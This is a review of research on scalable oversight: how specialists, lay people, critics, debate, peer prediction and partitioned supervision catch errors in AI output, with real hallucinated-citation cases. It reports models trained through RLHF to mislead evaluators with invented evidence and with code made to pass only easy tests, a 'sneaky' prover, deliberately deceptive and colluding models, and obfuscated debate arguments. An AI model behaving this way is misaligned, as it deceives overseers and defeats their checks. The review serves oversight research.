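The specialists in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study noticed contradictions more readily. Five of the ten pointed out a self-contradiction before they saw the checklist. The table shows how many specialists noticed some of the other errors. The researchers did not test outsiders, so the last column is an inference from their examples.

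| Error | Specialists who noticed it unprompted | Specialists who noticed it later, with the checklist | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction | 5 | 0 | Usually the answer alone |
| Answering a different question | 1 | 2 | The question and the answer |
| Invented page, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 | The original paper |
| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 | A search |
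| Missing the paper's main point | 8 | 1 | A good understanding of the paper |
| Misinterpreting the paper | 10 | 0 | Often field knowledge |

The system once referred to "all three papers" when discussing four, which an outsider could have caught by counting. It also cited page 13 of a ten-page article. When a specialist asked how diffractive optics are made, the system described their properties and uses instead. The specialist said most of the response was true, but an outsider could have seen that it did not answer the question.

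Other contradictions were harder for non-experts to see. A specialist asked about the benefits of a safety system during "nominal operation", although the system worked only in a crash. He explained that a reader needs background knowledge to know that a crash cannot count as nominal operation. A non-expert who knows that contradictory claims cannot both be true could still miss this contradiction.

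The table shows how many specialists noticed each type of error at least once. It doesn't show the percentage of errors they caught, because each specialist read different answers and nobody counted every error in them. Because the papers were their own, the specialists probably caught more errors than other scientists in the same field would have, and the gap between the specialists and laypeople is even larger.

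### How well teachers caught planted errors

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested whether people would notice errors planted in some of an AI judge's scores. They recruited 12 people with teaching experience and at least an undergraduate degree to rate 12 educational videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as accuracy and pace. The participants then saw the AI judge's scores and explanations and said how far they agreed. Each planted error changed a score by at least two points. The participants were warned that the AI judge could be wrong, but not that anyone had changed its scores.

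The teachers disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted errors and with 10% of the AI judge's correct scores. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. Dong and colleagues excluded errors that required outside knowledge, so a viewer could check each planted error by watching the video.

| Study | Judges | Errors rejected | Correct work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
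| Shekar and colleagues | Members of the public reading GPT-3's medical advice | 13% | 5% |
| Denecke and Gabarron | Members of the public reading deliberately inaccurate medical advice | 58% | 14% |
| Dong and colleagues | Teachers checking altered scores | 44% | 10% |

The public did better in Denecke and Gabarron's survey than the teachers did in *EduPanel*. The tasks and errors were too different to show that laypeople judge AI better than experts, but the results in the table suggest that how blatant an error is can matter as much as whether the person checking is an expert.

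The teachers were also not experts in every subject they rated. A video about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, said that DNA is copied during prophase I, but the cell copies its DNA before division starts. All 12 teachers accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they rated the video alone, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI judge, which used Google's Gemini 3 Flash, flagged the mistake. The teachers were non-experts on this point, and the video contained no contradiction that could have alerted them to the mistake.

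### Training for human approval

The errors in these studies were either planted or ones a model happened to make. Training can also change how easy a model's errors are to catch. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment on this. The researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train small models to win approval, and measured how often people accepted the models' wrong answers before and after this training.

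Evaluators judged a model's work on two tasks. In the first, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could consult the story but had only three minutes. In the second, a model wrote a computer program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

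Having people score answers during training would have cost too much, so two reward models scored the answers about stories. One had learned from people's judgments of arguments about stories, and the other from the preferences of chatbot users. For the programs, the researchers had noticed in a pilot study that students usually wrote only two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests, even if it failed harder ones.

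| Training reward | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before → after training | All evaluations that were wrong, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The evaluators approved more of the answers after training, but the models were hardly any more accurate. After the first kind of training, the evaluators' judgments were less accurate than chance. The evaluators reported that the model invented evidence or chose it selectively, and Wen and colleagues also describe "consistent but untruthful arguments". The programs became less readable and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for. As in the earlier calculation about reports, the judge then learns less from a pass.

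But the story experiment had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found in the code that the training software had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the stories at all. When they reran the training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of the questions. Neither the model nor the reward model could determine which answer was right, so the model could improve its score only by arguing more persuasively.

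The critics then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of staying flat. They tested only one of the two rewards used in the story task and did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators. In the programming task, they found that the software had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. This fault was milder, and they did not correct it and retest. According to the critique, Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was deliberate, because real human judges also have limited information. The original paper does not mention this.

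The critique greatly weakens the experiment as evidence about how commercial chatbots turn out, because a developer would normally let the model read the text it is answering questions about. The faulty version is closer to a lay judge's position, because a reward model that has never seen the story can assess only how convincing an argument sounds, much like a patient judging an argument about kidneys. Even so, the result is fragile. When the critics put the cuts back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen in their rerun of the original training.

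The experiment also tested lack of time more than lack of knowledge. The evaluators had the stories in front of them and could have found the right answer by reading for longer, which a patient without medical knowledge often cannot do. Wen and colleagues did not test whether the arguments persuaded people because of their consistency, their fluency or their invented quotations.

### Training for answers that are easy to check

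Developers can also reward a model for making its work easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with primary-school mathematics problems. They repeatedly trained three kinds of model against one another:

- A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct.
- A "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept.
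- A "sneaky" prover learned to write wrong solutions that the verifier would accept.

The sneaky prover's attempts exposed the verifier's weaknesses, and the verifier became harder to fool. The helpful prover then had to write solutions that a weak but suspicious reader could follow. As training went on, people checking solutions under time pressure judged the helpful prover's work more accurately. The Decoder reported that they made nearly twice as many mistakes on solutions from a model trained only to be correct.

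The same people became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. The method therefore produced both a model whose correct work was easier to check and one whose wrong work was harder to catch. A developer would release only the helpful model, but people could not have told the two apart by how convincing their solutions looked. The developer knew which was which because the training had used the correct answers to the problems. Those answers are missing when people most need help, such as with a new medical question or an unsolved problem in mathematics.

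Primary-school mathematics also makes checking unusually easy. The problem provides the facts and the rest is arithmetic, so an adult who can follow every step can establish that the solution is right. Kirchner and colleagues' results therefore don't separate coherence from clear writing, or show that people can check a clear argument whose premises take field knowledge to judge.

The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct, a loss in accuracy that researchers call the "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, a follow-up presented at a 2026 conference, proposes dividing the work between two models. A solver learns to be as accurate as possible, and a separate "translator" then learns to rewrite the solver's finished solutions so that they are easier to check.

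Such a translator could help with correct but badly written proofs, which may include some in OpenAI's mathematics papers. It would help less with the painkiller report. It could set out the reasoning behind the 400 mg dose in short, clear steps, including the claim that the drug is safe for people with kidney disease. The patient would see what the advice depended on, but would still have to ask a pharmacist whether that claim was true.

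## Experiments on judges helped by critiques, debate and other models

Readers of the heart failure article found very few discrepancies on their own, but many could use the discrepancies once someone had marked them, which an AI system could do. If one model writes the drug report and another adds a warning that 400 mg is dangerous for people with kidney disease, the patient can check that one claim instead of the whole report. This helps only if the warning is right and the patient can confirm it.

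### Critics that point out errors

In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues trained language models to criticise summaries. People who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws than they did without help, according to *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). But anyone with the original text can check a criticism of a summary, whereas writing or checking a criticism of medical advice often takes medical knowledge.

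To test whether models can write such criticism, Recchia and colleagues collected long solutions to hard problems in medicine, science, mathematics, law, programming and Lojban, an invented language. Some of the solutions were correct, and specialists had recorded or confirmed the errors in most of the others. For 191 graduate-level science questions, specialists tried to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert who had time to search the internet.

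Five models from late 2024 and early 2025 had to decide whether each piece of work was flawed and, if so, identify the error. Human experts did the same for some of the pieces.

| Material | Experts' verdicts that were right | Flawed items where experts identified the recorded error |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to difficult medical questions | 58% | 34% |
| Sentences in arguments about surgery | 91% | 85% |
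| Sentences in arguments about law | 90% | 59% |
| Sentences in arguments about Lojban | 92% | 87% |
| Explanations of whether a program works | 92% | 60% |

On the medical questions, a single clinician accepted 92% of the correct answers but recognised only 44% of the flawed ones. The researchers had chosen questions that a GPT-4 model usually got wrong, so these errors were probably harder to catch than most. Almost all of the five models did better than the clinician on these questions, but all five did much worse than the human expert on Lojban.

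Some models could tell that a solution was flawed but not why. On the graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o recognised flawed solutions about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, but was much worse at identifying the error. A critic like that could mislead a lay judge. If it correctly flags the drug report as flawed but points to the wrong sentence, the patient may look up that sentence, find it true and trust the rest.

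The study's models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may well be better critics. The study also had no lay judges, so it measured whether a critic can find an expert-level error but not whether a layperson would believe the critic.

### How a debate narrows a dispute

A critic can also invent a flaw. The patient then needs a second critic to check the first, and perhaps a third to check the second. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game that continues this process until it reaches a claim that a human judge can decide. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, each trying only to win. The judge picks the system that said the most true and useful things.

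For example, suppose that a debater called Alice claims there are 19 prime numbers below 64, when there are actually 18. Her opponent, Bob, disagrees, so she has to split her total between the two halves of the range. She says that there are 11 primes below 32, which is true, and 8 from 32 to 63, which is one too many. Bob challenges the upper half, and Alice has to split that as well. Each time, she must put the extra prime somewhere, and Bob challenges the half that contains it. After six splits, she has to claim that a particular number, perhaps 49, is prime. The judge works out that 49 is 7 times 7, and Alice loses.

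The judge only had to add up Alice's totals and test one number. A range of about a billion numbers would take 30 splits, so the judge's work hardly grows as the range gets larger. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have found no false total to challenge.

Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Without debate, a judge with limited computing time can settle problems in the class NP, where a correct answer comes with a proof that is quick to check. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. Irving and colleagues called this an analogy, because people are not algorithms and real AI systems do not play perfectly.

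With human judges, debate depends on what the paper calls its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Goldman's idea of dialectical superiority relies on a similar assumption, but in AI debate developers can train both sides to look for each other's mistakes.

### The kidney dose in a debate

Suppose Alice defends the drug report's dose of 400 mg for everyone. Bob objects that the drug builds up in people with kidney disease, because their kidneys remove it too slowly. Alice replies that the liver breaks down all of the drug before it reaches the kidneys. Bob points to a table in the report showing that 70% of the drug leaves the body unchanged in urine.

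The judge can now see a contradiction, because the liver cannot have broken down a drug that comes out unchanged. Nothing in the summary, the text or the dosing table had revealed a problem. Alice had to defend the dose with a new claim, which conflicted with a figure elsewhere in the report. The judge knows that her defence fails, but not whether the build-up is dangerous at 400 mg.

If the report contains no such table, Bob may say 70% and Alice 5%, and the judge cannot tell who is right. Irving and colleagues recognised this limit, noting that debaters can reveal small parts of a huge body of evidence only if those parts cannot be false. Otherwise, they write, it is like debating a coin toss when nobody ever shows the coin. For the painkiller, Bob could show the judge a sentence in the medicine regulator's guidance saying that people with kidney disease should take half the dose. The judge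 would then have to trust the regulator, but would not need to understand pharmacology.

Bob can also point out what the report omits, such as the liver test, and show the judge a guideline that requires it. This is a large advantage because most of the severe errors Wu and colleagues found in AI medical advice were omissions.

A judge can get a debate wrong by deciding too early. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about where to go on holiday, in which Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Bali sounds better until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an express passport service takes only two weeks. The judge could have felt certain after any of these statements. The debate should end when one side has nothing more to say that could change the judge's mind, but that may require more reading than a non-expert judge, such as a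 patient, is willing to do.

### Judges who lack a text and judges who lack a skill

Irving and colleagues first tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that received only a few pixels of each image, and the debaters chose which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The pixels were always genuine, so a dishonest debater could mislead the judge only by choosing which ones to show.

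In most experiments with human judges, the judges answered questions about a long story that they could not read in full, while the debaters could read it and quote from it. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that reading one argument for each answer did not help people. Longer debates worked better. Judges in a 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single adviser. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues reported that human judges were right 60% of the time with neither the story nor a debate, and 88% of the time after a debate between language models. For weaker language models acting as judges, accuracy rose from 48% to 76%.

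These judges had not seen the text, but they could understand the right quotation once a debater produced it. A patient judging the kidney dose lacks knowledge of the field, so a quotation from a pharmacology paper may not help. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared the two situations, using weaker language models as judges. When the judges could not see a text, they did better with a debate than when they answered directly. The results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where the judges had all the information but were less capable than the debaters.

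The choice of baseline also made debate look better. The single adviser in Michael and colleagues' study argued for the right answer only half the time, so a judge who always agreed would have scored 50%. If people consult an AI system that is right 90% of the time, a judge who always agrees with it scores 90%, and a method that gives 84% would lower that score.

Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy, in which an adviser argues for whichever answer it chooses. Debate had no consistent advantage over this tougher baseline. Judges did better with debate when the adviser chose the wrong answer, but worse when it chose the right one.

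### Helping people without beating the AI

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who simply chatted with an unreliable language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone. The researchers thought that cross-examining the model had helped.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reexamined the transcripts and doubted this explanation. On questions of factual knowledge, people whose final answer was right had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for people whose final answer was wrong. Accuracy was highest among people who sent no messages. The same pattern appeared when the study was repeated with a stronger model, though not on questions about long stories.

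Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered by themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. In a hypothetical case where a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions and the model is right about 70% of the rest, the pair would score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 79%, compared with about 70% for the model alone. The person adds nine points without detecting any errors on questions they couldn't already answer. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the gain falls to 1.5 points, and if the model knows everything the person knows, there is no gain.

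The transcripts don't prove that people did this. Harder questions probably led to both longer conversations and more mistakes, which would produce the same pattern even if cross-examination helped.

Recchia and colleagues ran an experiment with questions that few participants could answer alone. They recruited 192 people online and gave each one four questions, about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, each with two possible answers. Participants chatted with GPT-3.5 before giving their final answer, and half of them first read an AI-written argument for each answer, a kind of one-round debate. GPT-3.5 alone was right about three of each person's four questions.

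| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before the chat | 55% |
| People after the chat | 69% |
| People after both arguments and the chat | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 75% |

The difference between the two groups of people could be due to chance. People who had only chatted did significantly worse than the model, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time.

When the model was wrong, however, people who had read the arguments on both sides were more accurate than people who had not, and the researchers found no matching loss in accuracy when the model was right. This is the result an overseer would most want, but it comes from an unplanned analysis, and each participant faced only one question that the model got wrong.

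In the extended version of the paper (2025), participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model was wrong. In 20 of these 72, the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the chat. In 12 others, participants succeeded by luck, by mistake, through prior knowledge or by breaking the rules. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of the model's errors, they got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together by probing it in different ways, or did both.

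Laypeople exposed some expert-level errors by checking for coherence. The researchers doubt that such checks will keep working, because they would probably fail against a model that deceives competently or holds consistent but false beliefs.

People also rejected some of the model's correct answers. The published figures imply that they were right about 82% of the time when the model was right. Catching 72 of the model's 192 errors raised their overall accuracy by about nine points, but rejecting its correct answers lowered it by about 13. That could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong dose is much worse than rejecting a right one. Overall accuracy weights the two mistakes equally, so it is an incomplete measure of oversight.

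### Twenty minutes of research

Participants in that experiment spent only about seven minutes on each question and could not look anything up. For their main study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in Britain to each answer 48 questions on the same kinds of subject over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a first guess, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

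The guidance made no significant difference. People who received it were right 73% of the time, people who didn't 74%, and GPT-4 75%. In the first of two waves of participants, those with guidance did slightly but significantly worse. The gap disappeared in the second wave, after the researchers changed the instructions and offered $15 for each correct answer. The guidance also gave no significant advantage on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, where the earlier experiment had found its one encouraging result.

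Poor guidance may be part of the reason. Specialists looked at the questions GPT-4 had written for the 12 problems it got wrong, and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Doing research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had concluded the AI was correct because they found nothing that contradicted it. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. It is also a failed coherence check, because participants treated the lack of conflict between the answer and what they had read as evidence, although their search might have missed the relevant fact. Their research still helped somewhat, since they moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right.

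Ten other people researched the questions without seeing an AI answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 88% and 90%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to establish much, but seeing the AI's answer first may bring both good and bad researchers closer to its level of accuracy.

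Recchia and colleagues say they know of no published test in which an oversight method helped human judges do better than open consultancy with a leading model. They note that they tested only simple methods, and none of their participants judged a debate with several rounds. The results, which come from 2023 models, are therefore weak evidence about whether a full debate would help a patient today, but they show that a fair test of debate has to compare it with accepting the AI's answer.

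### Long arguments with one false step

Debate also has a theoretical weakness. In the example with prime numbers, Bob always knew which half of the range contained the false total. In other debates, Alice can divide her argument into many steps, one of which is false, without either debater being able to find the false step. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this in 2020 and called it the problem of obfuscated arguments.

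*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) takes an example from Barnes about whether a large number is prime. Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes. Alice claims that it is prime and splits her claim into statements that it has no factor in one range, none in the next, and so on. Exactly one of these statements is false. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, but the test doesn't find the factors, and finding them could take longer than the age of the universe. He therefore knows that Alice is wrong but can't tell the judge which statement is false.

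For this question, Bob could show the judge the quick test instead, but many questions have no such shortcut. Alice might defend the 400 mg dose with 100 claims about how the body handles the drug, one of them false. If Bob has to challenge one at random, he has a 1% chance of picking the false one. Otherwise, the judge sees Alice's claim survive and sides with her. In that case, the judge can't tell her argument from an honest one with 100 true claims.

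This kind of argument also passes a coherence check, since its claims don't contradict one another. The judge may even be right that each claim is 99% likely to be true. But if the claims are independent and the conclusion needs all 100 of them, the chance that it holds is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

In the prover-estimator method, Alice, the prover, still breaks the question into smaller claims, but Bob, the estimator, gives each claim a probability instead of having to find the false one. Alice then has to show that one of his probabilities is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither of them can tell the false claim from the true ones, Bob can give each a probability of 99% and Alice can't show that he is far off. She therefore no longer gains anything by hiding a mistake where nobody can find it.

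The paper proves that an honest debater can win under this method with about as much computing power as the opponent. The proof assumes arguments are stable, meaning small errors in the probabilities do not change the conclusion. The argument with 100 claims is not stable, since raising every claim's probability from 99% to 100% would raise the conclusion's probability from 37% to 100%. Alice would need a different argument for the dose, perhaps one with several independent lines of evidence. Some true conclusions may have no stable argument, and the proof does not cover those.

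An older proof dealt with a related problem, which was that the honest side in the 2018 version of debate might need an impractical amount of computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that the honest side can win in a manageable number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses vastly more. Neither proof shows how well a person will judge the small claim at the end. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Britain's AI Security Institute and co-authors, outlines how developers might use debate to argue that a system is safe. They would have to establish four claims, one of which is that a system that debates well is mostly honest. That claim could fail if human judges make predictable mistakes.

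### Debaters who out-persuade people

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether people could accurately judge a debate if the debaters were better than them at persuasion and deception. By 2026 AI systems were better than people at persuasion, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had participants chat with either an AI system or a human about British policy questions, and measured how much the participants' views changed. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

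| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in percentage points of opinion change |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Elite debaters after coaching, against an AI limited to human speed and length | 0.0 |

The AI systems also raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did in the same kind of chat.

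These questions have no correct answers, so the study measured how much people changed their opinions, not whether they got closer to the truth. A system that can shift opinions on immigration may still fail to persuade people that a dose is correct when it isn't, if an opponent keeps objecting. In a debate between two AI systems, both sides have the same persuasive advantage, and the honest one may benefit more from it. The danger of being misled is greatest for a patient who hears from only one system.

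In the experiment in the last row of the table, the AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply and the human debaters 54. The AI systems lost their lead when they had to write as briefly and slowly as a person. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the advantage to how much information the systems deliver. As a precaution, a judge could therefore limit debaters to a few sentences. This may make them less persuasive, and would also make it harder for Alice to bring 100 claims. But the limit applies to the honest side too, which may need more than a few sentences to explain why a dose is dangerous.

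### Scoring answers without judging them

Another approach is to stop asking the judge who is right. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction, which economists developed for surveys and other situations where nobody can check the answers. Several AI systems answer the same question. A separate model then tries to predict one system's answer, first without help and then after reading another system's answer. The system whose answer it read earns

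ln(probability with help) − ln(probability without help).

Suppose the predicting model gives a 50% chance that system B will recommend halving the dose for kidney patients, then raises this to 80% after reading system A's answer. If B recommends halving the dose, A scores ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, but it would have scored −0.92 if its answer had lowered the probability to 20%. The idea is that an informed and honest answer contains information about the world, and so helps to predict what other informed systems will write.

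The predicting model can be far weaker than the systems it scores. Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, which cut its accuracy from 50.8% to as little as 34.2%. They then retrained it to give answers with high peer prediction scores. They report that this recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the predicting model had only 135 million parameters. This retraining worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly.

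Peer prediction became better at exposing deceptive systems as the gap in ability grew. Models that judged answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive systems five to twenty times their size, while peer prediction still worked against systems more than a hundred times larger. Qiu and colleagues compare the predicting model to a juror. A juror who knows the subject can guess what a witness will say without help, but one who doesn't must rely on what others say, so an honest informant greatly improves the guess and a dishonest one greatly worsens it.

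The method rewards a system for reporting what it believes, even if the belief is false. If every system believes that 400 mg is safe for people with kidney disease, their answers will predict one another very well. The studies of correlated mistakes found that language models share many errors, so this could happen often. The mathematical guarantee also assumes either that the participants share background beliefs or that there are many participants with sufficiently varied beliefs.

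In one test with four systems, the method penalised a single deceptive system but rewarded deceptive systems when they made up at least half the group. Its guarantee covers a system that deceives alone, and Qiu and colleagues leave the problem of colluding systems largely open.

Results also varied by subject. The correlation between peer prediction scores and accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method generally worked better on questions that require reasoning than on those that require facts, but lay judges need more help with facts than with reasoning.

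### Specialists who only rule answers out

Some questions are too broad for any one specialist to answer. A cardiologist, for example, may be unable to name a patient's disease but still be sure that it is not a heart condition. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such partial answers.

Suppose that each case has five possible diagnoses from five different fields. For each case, the organisers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the diagnosis from their field is correct. If the specialist says no, that rules out one of the four wrong diagnoses. A system that is right will never have chosen it, while a system that is wrong will have chosen it a quarter of the time. If the system's diagnosis is the one ruled out in 10% of these cases, it must be wrong in about 40% of them. In general, with K options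 and a share r of cases in which the specialist rules out the system's answer, the system's accuracy is

1 − (K − 1)r.

Each "no" carries less information than a full diagnosis, so the organisers in this example would need about six times as many cases to estimate the system's accuracy equally well. That may still be cheaper than finding people who can diagnose every case. The researchers report that the method worked for evaluating language models, and that they could also use the partial answers to improve an AI system automatically.

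The formula assumes that each wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out. If specialists choose what to reject, they may pick the most obviously wrong diagnoses, which a good system would never have suggested. This would make r too low and the system look more accurate than it is. The method also needs a fixed list of answers, so it cannot measure how often a system leaves out a precaution.

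A patient can't tell from a score for the whole system whether their own diagnosis is right, unless a specialist happens to have ruled it out. The drug report is well suited to this kind of help, because a kidney specialist may not know the best treatment for back pain but can reject 400 mg for her own patients if somebody thinks to ask her.

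## How errors in AI-written work were found in practice

In most of the experiments so far, researchers knew where the errors were because they had planted them or already had the right answers. Outside experiments, an error is known only if someone notices it. Courts, conferences, a government department and AI companies have all accepted or published faulty AI-written work, and the record of who spotted the faults shows which checks people use in practice.

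### Invented court cases

Some lawyers have filed documents that rely on legal precedents invented by chatbots. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline in New York. In 2023 his lawyers cited several judgments that did not exist. The airline's lawyers noticed because they could not find the cases, and neither could the judge. One of the passenger's lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT had wrongly answered that it was.

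The judge ordered the lawyers to supply the judgments, and they filed texts that ChatGPT had written. One began as a lawsuit over a man's death, then turned into a complaint by a different man about an overbooked flight. A reader with no legal training could see that this made no sense, but failed searches had already exposed the cases as fake.

Invented cases can also get past a judge. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia trial judge refused to reopen a divorce in an order that relied on two cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order. The wife pointed this out on appeal, and the husband's lawyer replied with eleven more citations that were either invented or irrelevant. In June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500. The trial judge could have discovered that the two cases did not exist by searching for them.

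Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* lists court decisions about AI-invented material, mostly false citations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at an estimated 712 in late December 2025, with about 90% of the decisions written that year. By 10 October 2026 the total was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill (2026).

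Searching for a case's name doesn't show whether a real judgment says what a filing claims it says. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve real documents before they answer. Checking those answers may require a lawyer.

### False references in research and government

Academic reviewers miss invented references too. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, leading conferences on machine learning and computer security, contained at least two probably invented references. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI writing, reported a lower rate for NeurIPS alone, with about 100 invented references in roughly 1% of the accepted papers. The true rate is therefore uncertain, but the reviewers of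 all these papers missed problems that a search could have revealed.

Someone credited with an invented article can recognise the mistake without searching. Retraction Watch (2025), a website that covers retracted research, reported that the publisher Springer Nature had flagged a paper citing an article that the website's cofounder never wrote.

Similar knowledge exposed errors in a report that Deloitte wrote for the Australian government in 2025 for about A$440,000. The report examined the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who do not meet their obligations. Deloitte delivered it with false references, and the employment department published it. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, then noticed that it attributed a book to a law professor he knew of. He had never heard of the book, and its subject was outside her field. He told reporters that he immediately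 suspected it was invented. He found up to 20 errors in the report, including an invented quotation from a court judgment.

Anyone could have searched a library catalogue for the book, but Rudge knew enough to tell which reference to doubt. An outsider would have had to check the references one by one, which the department evidently had not done.

Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used a version of GPT-4o and agreed to repay part of its fee. The department said the report's substance had not changed. Rudge objected that the new version sometimes replaced one false reference with several real ones, which he took as a sign that the original claims were not based on any particular evidence. A reader who looked up only the new references would find that they all existed and might never learn that the writers had found them after reaching their conclusions.

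### AI research that experts rejected

A research project can be bad without containing a small, definite mistake such as a false reference. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of access to the model and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as conference reviewers would. Ordinary NeurIPS reviewers may not be specialists, and the conference does not expect them to verify every line.

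One question was about the personas, or characters, that a language model can adopt, and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when new data differs from the data a prediction system learned from. The agents did all the programming and ran hundreds of experiments, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The table lists some of the faults that the authors or the research team found. The last column is inferred from their descriptions, because no outsiders took part.

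| Fault | Paper | What an outsider would need to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, unclear writing | Both | The paper |
| Main text over the nine-page limit | Both | The conference's rules |
| No figures in the main text | Personas | The paper |
| A sweeping conclusion from a few failed attempts | Data | The paper, and patience to follow the argument |
| Hand-picked personality traits | Personas | The paper, but field knowledge to judge how much it matters |
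| A possibly circular measure | Personas | An understanding of the method |
| Little that earlier papers had not already done | Data | Knowledge of those papers |

Of these errors, the sweeping conclusion is the one a coherence check comes closest to catching. The agent tried a few signals from inside the prediction system, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". An outsider can see that the conclusion doesn't follow. But it would have been reasonable, though unproven, if the agent had tried nearly every promising signal, and only someone who knows the field can say how many remained.

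The visible faults would have put off many outsiders, but they were not the most serious ones. Better writing and a few figures would have hidden the warning signs without fixing the weak experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had already asked the agents to rewrite the papers because the first versions were unreadable.

An outsider could also have asked another AI system for a review. The agents did this repeatedly, and their own reviewing program never recommended acceptance. Its final reviews raised many of the experts' objections, but listed the most damaging ones among many minor concerns. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports. Kirgis and colleagues point out that with only two papers, both bad, they can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognise quality or reject everything.

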